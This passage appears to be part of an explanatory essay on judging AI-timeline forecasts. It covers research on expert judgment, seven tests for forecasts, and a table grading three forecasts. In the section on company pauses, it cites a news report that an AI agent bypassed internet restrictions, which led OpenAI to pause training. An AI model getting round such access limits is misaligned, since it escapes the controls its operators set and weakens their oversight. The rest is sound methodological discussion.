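These four results came from the same kind of language model, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. The forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. In 2024, machines for capturing carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes, while the median expert had expected 0.60 million. Across all the questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median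 of everyone's answers was considerably more accurate, but it still didn't beat the rule that extended the trend.

### When expert judgment works

Psychologists have studied which kinds of work let experts develop good judgment. Armstrong and Sotala compiled the main findings from a 1992 paper by James Shanteau and a 2009 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein:

| Experts tend to judge well when | Experts tend to judge badly when |
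|---|---|
| What they are judging stays the same | It keeps changing |
| They make decisions about things | They make decisions about behavior |
| They agree about what they are looking at | They disagree about it |
| The problem is fairly predictable | It is less predictable |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
| The task repeats | The task is unique |
| They get feedback | They get none |
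| Objective analysis is possible | Only subjective analysis is possible |
| The problem breaks into parts | It does not |
| Decision aids are common | Decision aids are rare |

In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala thought that AI forecasting clearly had only one of the features associated with good expert judgment, which was that people expect some errors. Measures such as METR's task horizons now allow more objective analysis, and tournaments give forecasters feedback within a few years. But the arrival of human-level AI would still be a unique event, and AI methods keep changing.

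The nuclear forecasts suggest that experts can forecast an outcome better when they know what it depends on. Tetlock and colleagues think a few questions could reproduce most of the experts' answers, such as whether a country had an active weapons program, whether it felt its survival was at risk, and whether allies could reassure it or sanctions deter it. The physics of a bomb had been known for decades, so experts could tell roughly how close a country was to building one. Nobody has an equally good list of questions for border changes. Human-level AI seems more like border changes in this respect, since no one has built it and researchers disagree about which ingredients are missing.

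### Outcomes, models and backtests

The evidence above, together with the failures of earlier AI predictions, suggests seven tests for a forecast. The most basic is whether people can later agree on whether it came true. In 1972 someone predicted that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual figure was about 370, so the forecast was wrong, but it passes this test. A 1964 forecast that automation would advance by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" fails, because nobody can say whether a good chess program would count.

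A forecaster can make a vague idea testable by naming a judge in advance. Open Philanthropy gives the example of a Metaculus question about a disputed kind of nuclear reaction. Two named people would decide the result, and three physicists would settle any disagreement between them. One question in the 2022 tournament was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. The question is easy to settle, but the answer depends on one person's opinion of whether the technology has arrived.

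A credible forecast should also come from an explicit model, so that other people can change an assumption and see how the date changes. Tetlock and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters in 1997. One thinks North Korea's government has a 20 percent chance of surviving ten years and a 90 percent chance of building a bomb if it does. The other puts survival at 90 percent and the bomb at 20 percent. Both give an 18 percent chance that the government survives and builds a bomb, and that number alone would not reveal their disagreement. Critics of Cotra's model could replace her estimate of algorithmic progress and recalculate the median, but they could not do the same with Good's guess of 1978 because it contained no assumptions to adjust.

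The method should also have worked on past data. A forecast of transistor prices from Farmer and Lafond's formula meets this requirement, because they had tested the formula on 53 technologies. A forecast that AI will multiply the speed of AI research does not yet meet it, because machines have never done most of the research in any field. The forecast may still be true, but its date depends on a number that nobody has been able to test. The 2022 tournament suggests that a method should also beat a simple rule, such as extending the trend, before its extra detail counts as a reason to trust it.

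### Honest ranges and early failures

A forecast should give probabilities, with a range as wide as the evidence requires. The nuclear experts met this standard, as their probabilities typically differed from how often things actually happened by only four or five percentage points. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of their list of innovations, but fewer than half came true. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, considers whether they meant something weaker, but points out that they gave 25 other, "less likely" innovations even odds, give or take a factor of five, which is between 17 and 83 percent. They must therefore have thought the main list was more than 83 percent likely.

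A reader can check whether a forecast's range is wide enough for the data behind it, even though the calibration of a single forecast can't be checked. When a trend is estimated from seven yearly changes, about three quarters of the variance in a twenty-year forecast comes from not knowing the true rate, according to the error formula for technology trends. A range of a year or two is therefore far too narrow for a forecast that extends METR's seven-year trend by twenty years. *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, a comment on Tetlock's study, applies the same standard to population forecasts, because governments use them to justify painful decisions about taxes and pensions.

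The probabilities for different dates should also be consistent with each other. If an event has probability *f* in each period and the periods are independent, its probability over *T* periods is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. A 1 percent yearly risk therefore comes to 63 percent over a century, but people often repeat the 1 percent or add up the years to get 100 percent. If the rate is constant, someone who gives human-level AI a 10 percent chance in the next five years has to give it 34 percent over twenty. A different figure is reasonable if the forecaster expects progress to speed up or slow down, but the forecaster should explain why.

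Forecasters should also make shorter-term predictions that could prove wrong before the main forecast comes due. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay did this, with 35 checkable claims about the following three years. Minsky's 1967 prediction that artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation gave readers nothing definite to check before the 1990s.

The evidence on whether early accuracy predicts later accuracy is mixed. Nuclear experts who were somewhat more accurate than generalists at five and ten years were also more accurate at 25. But the Forecasting Research Institute found no relationship between people's accuracy on the first 38 questions and their views on the danger of human extinction. One likely reason is that the nuclear experts were forecasting the same process at all three dates, while skill at predicting the price of hydrogen may have little to do with skill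 at predicting AI in 2100. Near-term predictions are most useful when they follow from the same assumptions as the final date. If a forecast assumes that the length of tasks AI can do will double every six months until it reaches a month of work, a year without a doubling is evidence against the whole forecast.

### Imagining a different history

Many trends have no known cause, which makes their assumptions hard to find. Armstrong and Sotala's "counterfactual resiliency check" helps to expose them. The forecaster imagines a slightly different history, changing only things that the model leaves out.

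Armstrong and Sotala give the example of a model by Robin Hanson, which predicts another technological revolution from the dates of earlier ones, including the industrial revolution. Suppose Protestantism was necessary for the industrial revolution and spread only because of Martin Luther. Without Luther, the industrial revolution would have come at another time or not at all, and Hanson's pattern would disappear. Anyone who accepts his model must therefore believe that something like Protestantism was bound to happen or that industry did not need it. Armstrong and Sotala found that the model conflicted with many plausible beliefs of this kind, while Moore's law did much better on the same check.

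The check is meant to uncover assumptions, so a model that fails it isn't necessarily wrong. To apply it to AI, suppose video games had never created a large market for graphics chips, which turned out to suit neural networks. Researchers would have had much less computing power, and a model like GPT-2 might have appeared years later. METR's trend would look quite different because it uses calendar dates, but the scaling law would probably look the same because it relates a network's error to its training compute. A forecast in units of compute would therefore hold in more versions of history than a forecast in years, but turning it into a date requires an assumption about spending.

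### Dependence on what people do

A forecast should state its assumptions about what governments and companies will do. One of the 1997 nuclear forecasters wrote that North Korea was "5 to 10 years away" and that Iran, Iraq and others had the means to build a bomb, but that Israel and the United States were watching and would make it difficult. This counts as a forecast because a reader can see which part depends on other governments. Extending the trend in METR's data to 2040 is speculation if it is done without stating the assumptions that companies will keep paying for larger models and that nobody will stop them.

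Companies showed in 2026 that they might pause their own AI development. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks that summer, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). In September it paused further work with tools on its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). Pauses of a few weeks hardly affect a twenty-year forecast, but governments might impose one of several years after a serious accident. That would affect the forecast a great deal, and past data on AI progress include no comparable pause.

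A forecast may change what people do. Chip companies used Moore's law to set their targets, which helped keep it true. Scaling laws gave AI companies a reason to pay for larger training runs, which then extended the trend. A warning can have the opposite effect. Tetlock and colleagues noticed that if governments come to believe nuclear deterrence is fragile, they may build more bombs or push for disarmament. A prediction of human-level AI by 2035 could similarly attract the investment that makes it happen or the regulation that delays it.

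A forecaster whose prediction fails can say afterward that people heeded the warning and changed the outcome. That excuse is credible only if the forecaster described the reaction in advance and estimated how far it would move the date.

### Forecasters with something to gain

Sarma and colleagues note that some leaders of AI companies expect artificial general intelligence within one to four years. They know about unpublished results, but they also need investors. Organizations that study the dangers of AI need donors, who are more likely to give if the danger seems near. A professor who has spent years calling AI overrated has a reputation to protect.

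Tetlock expected a similar bias among his experts, since a nuclear specialist matters more if nuclear weapons are spreading. But when nuclear experts gave a country more than a 50 percent chance of getting them, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for non-experts. This result may not apply to AI forecasts, because Tetlock promised his experts anonymity, while most AI forecasts are public statements that the forecasters' employers, funders and colleagues will read.

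Sincere reports can mislead too. In a 2025 randomized trial at METR, Joel Becker and others had experienced programmers do some of their work with AI tools and some without. The tools made the programmers 19 percent slower, but they believed they were 20 percent faster. The trial used early-2025 tools, so it is weak evidence about the tools of 2026, but it is a good reason not to estimate the speed of AI research by asking the researchers. Sarma and colleagues note that the companies own the most informative records, such as logs of who wrote which code. They recommend that the people who test influential forecasting models be independent of the organizations whose future is at issue.

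A reader with no access to such records can try an exercise that Armstrong and Sotala suggest for the opinions of non-experts, which is to imagine the same argument coming from the Archbishop of Canterbury or Warren Buffett. If the argument becomes much less convincing, the reader was persuaded partly by the author's name.

### Three forecasts compared

The table applies the seven tests to Simon's claim that by 1980 machines would do any work a man can do, to Finnveden's forecast from the results of GPT-3, and to the AI Futures Project's model of the path to superintelligence. The grades are judgments, and other readers might grade a few differently.

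| Test | Simon, 1960 | Finnveden, 2020 | AI Futures Project, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can check the outcome | Partly: a date, but no agreed list of work | Yes: scores on named benchmarks | Partly: no agreed test for superintelligence |
| Explicit model | No | Yes: links compute, loss and scores | Yes: users can change the settings |
| Success on past data | No | No, though later models gave a check | Partly: no past data on AI-led research |
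| Range that fits the data | No range | Partly: ranges for cost, loose odds for the rest | Partly: one setting moves the date by over a decade |
| Nearer predictions | Yes: machines to match human problem-solving by 1970 | Yes: scores at each level of compute | Yes: task horizons over the next few years |
| Survives a different history | Unclear: no stated mechanism | Mostly, because it uses compute | Doubtful: new methods must keep arriving on time |
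| States what it depends on | No | Yes: budgets, chip prices, better methods | Mostly: faster doublings and AI speeding up research |

Simon does better on one criterion than his reputation suggests, because he gave a ten-year deadline as well as a twenty-year one. A reader who saw the first deadline missed in 1970 had ten years' warning that the 1980 one might be missed too.

Finnveden's forecast gets the best grades overall, partly because it claims the least. It predicted only benchmark scores, not when AI would reach human level. It was also too cautious, so high grades don't guarantee accuracy. The AI Futures Project does try to predict when AI will reach human level, which is harder, and its weakest grades are on the steps that go beyond existing data. Any forecast of human-level AI needs such steps, so a forecaster with perfect grades has probably answered an easier question.

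### Forecasting something that has never happened

All seven tests come from experience with past events, such as falling prices and countries building bombs. Human-level AI has no precedent. A method can pass every test on ordinary progress and still fail to forecast human-level AI, however many earlier successes it has had.

In Tetlock's data, for example, nuclear experts in 1997 gave a 5 percent chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years, while non-experts gave 13 percent. No weapon was used, so the experts scored better. If one had been used, the experts would have scored worse, despite having the best record on ordinary questions. That record did not help with the longer dates either, because both groups put the chance at about 30 percent within 50 years and 40 percent within a century.

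Sarma and colleagues similarly conclude that AI forecasting as a whole lacks resolved forecasts to calibrate against. The 2022 tournament had supplied a few by mid-2025, but none concerned the arrival of human-level AI.

The objection is correct about validation, but it doesn't follow that all forecasts are equally bad. Tetlock and colleagues reply to skeptics that giving good forecasters no extra weight would make sense only if we were certain that some break with the past had made their record uninformative. Stating a forecast's assumptions also improves it, whatever happens later, because readers can't correct a forecast for a failed assumption they don't know about. Nobody has shown that forecasts passing these tests come true more often, so the tests rank forecasts by how much a reader can learn from them.

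Forecasts can also help people compare scenarios without settling which is likeliest. Sarma and colleagues compare this to the work of military planners, who prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. They add that a 20 percent chance of some event is of little use to an official unless the forecast also shows how a decision would change it. An official could take two curves that fit METR's data equally well, one reaching a month of work in 2028 and the other leveling off, and ask which policies would be sensible under both. The official could also decide now what to do if an AI system completes a several-week software project by itself, one of the triggers Sarma and colleagues propose for revising long timelines.

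Rival forecasters could make such comparisons more precise by designing a test together and stating beforehand how likely each thinks a given result is, as Tetlock and colleagues propose. Suppose an optimist gives an 80 percent chance that AI will have a one-month task horizon by the end of 2028, and a skeptic gives 20 percent. The evidence would favor the optimist by four to one if this happens and the skeptic by the same ratio if it doesn't. An observer who had trusted both equally would then give one forecaster four times as much weight as the other, years before anyone knew when human-level AI would arrive. Someone would first have to build enough month-long tasks for this test, since METR's current tasks cannot reliably measure a horizon of more than 16 hours.
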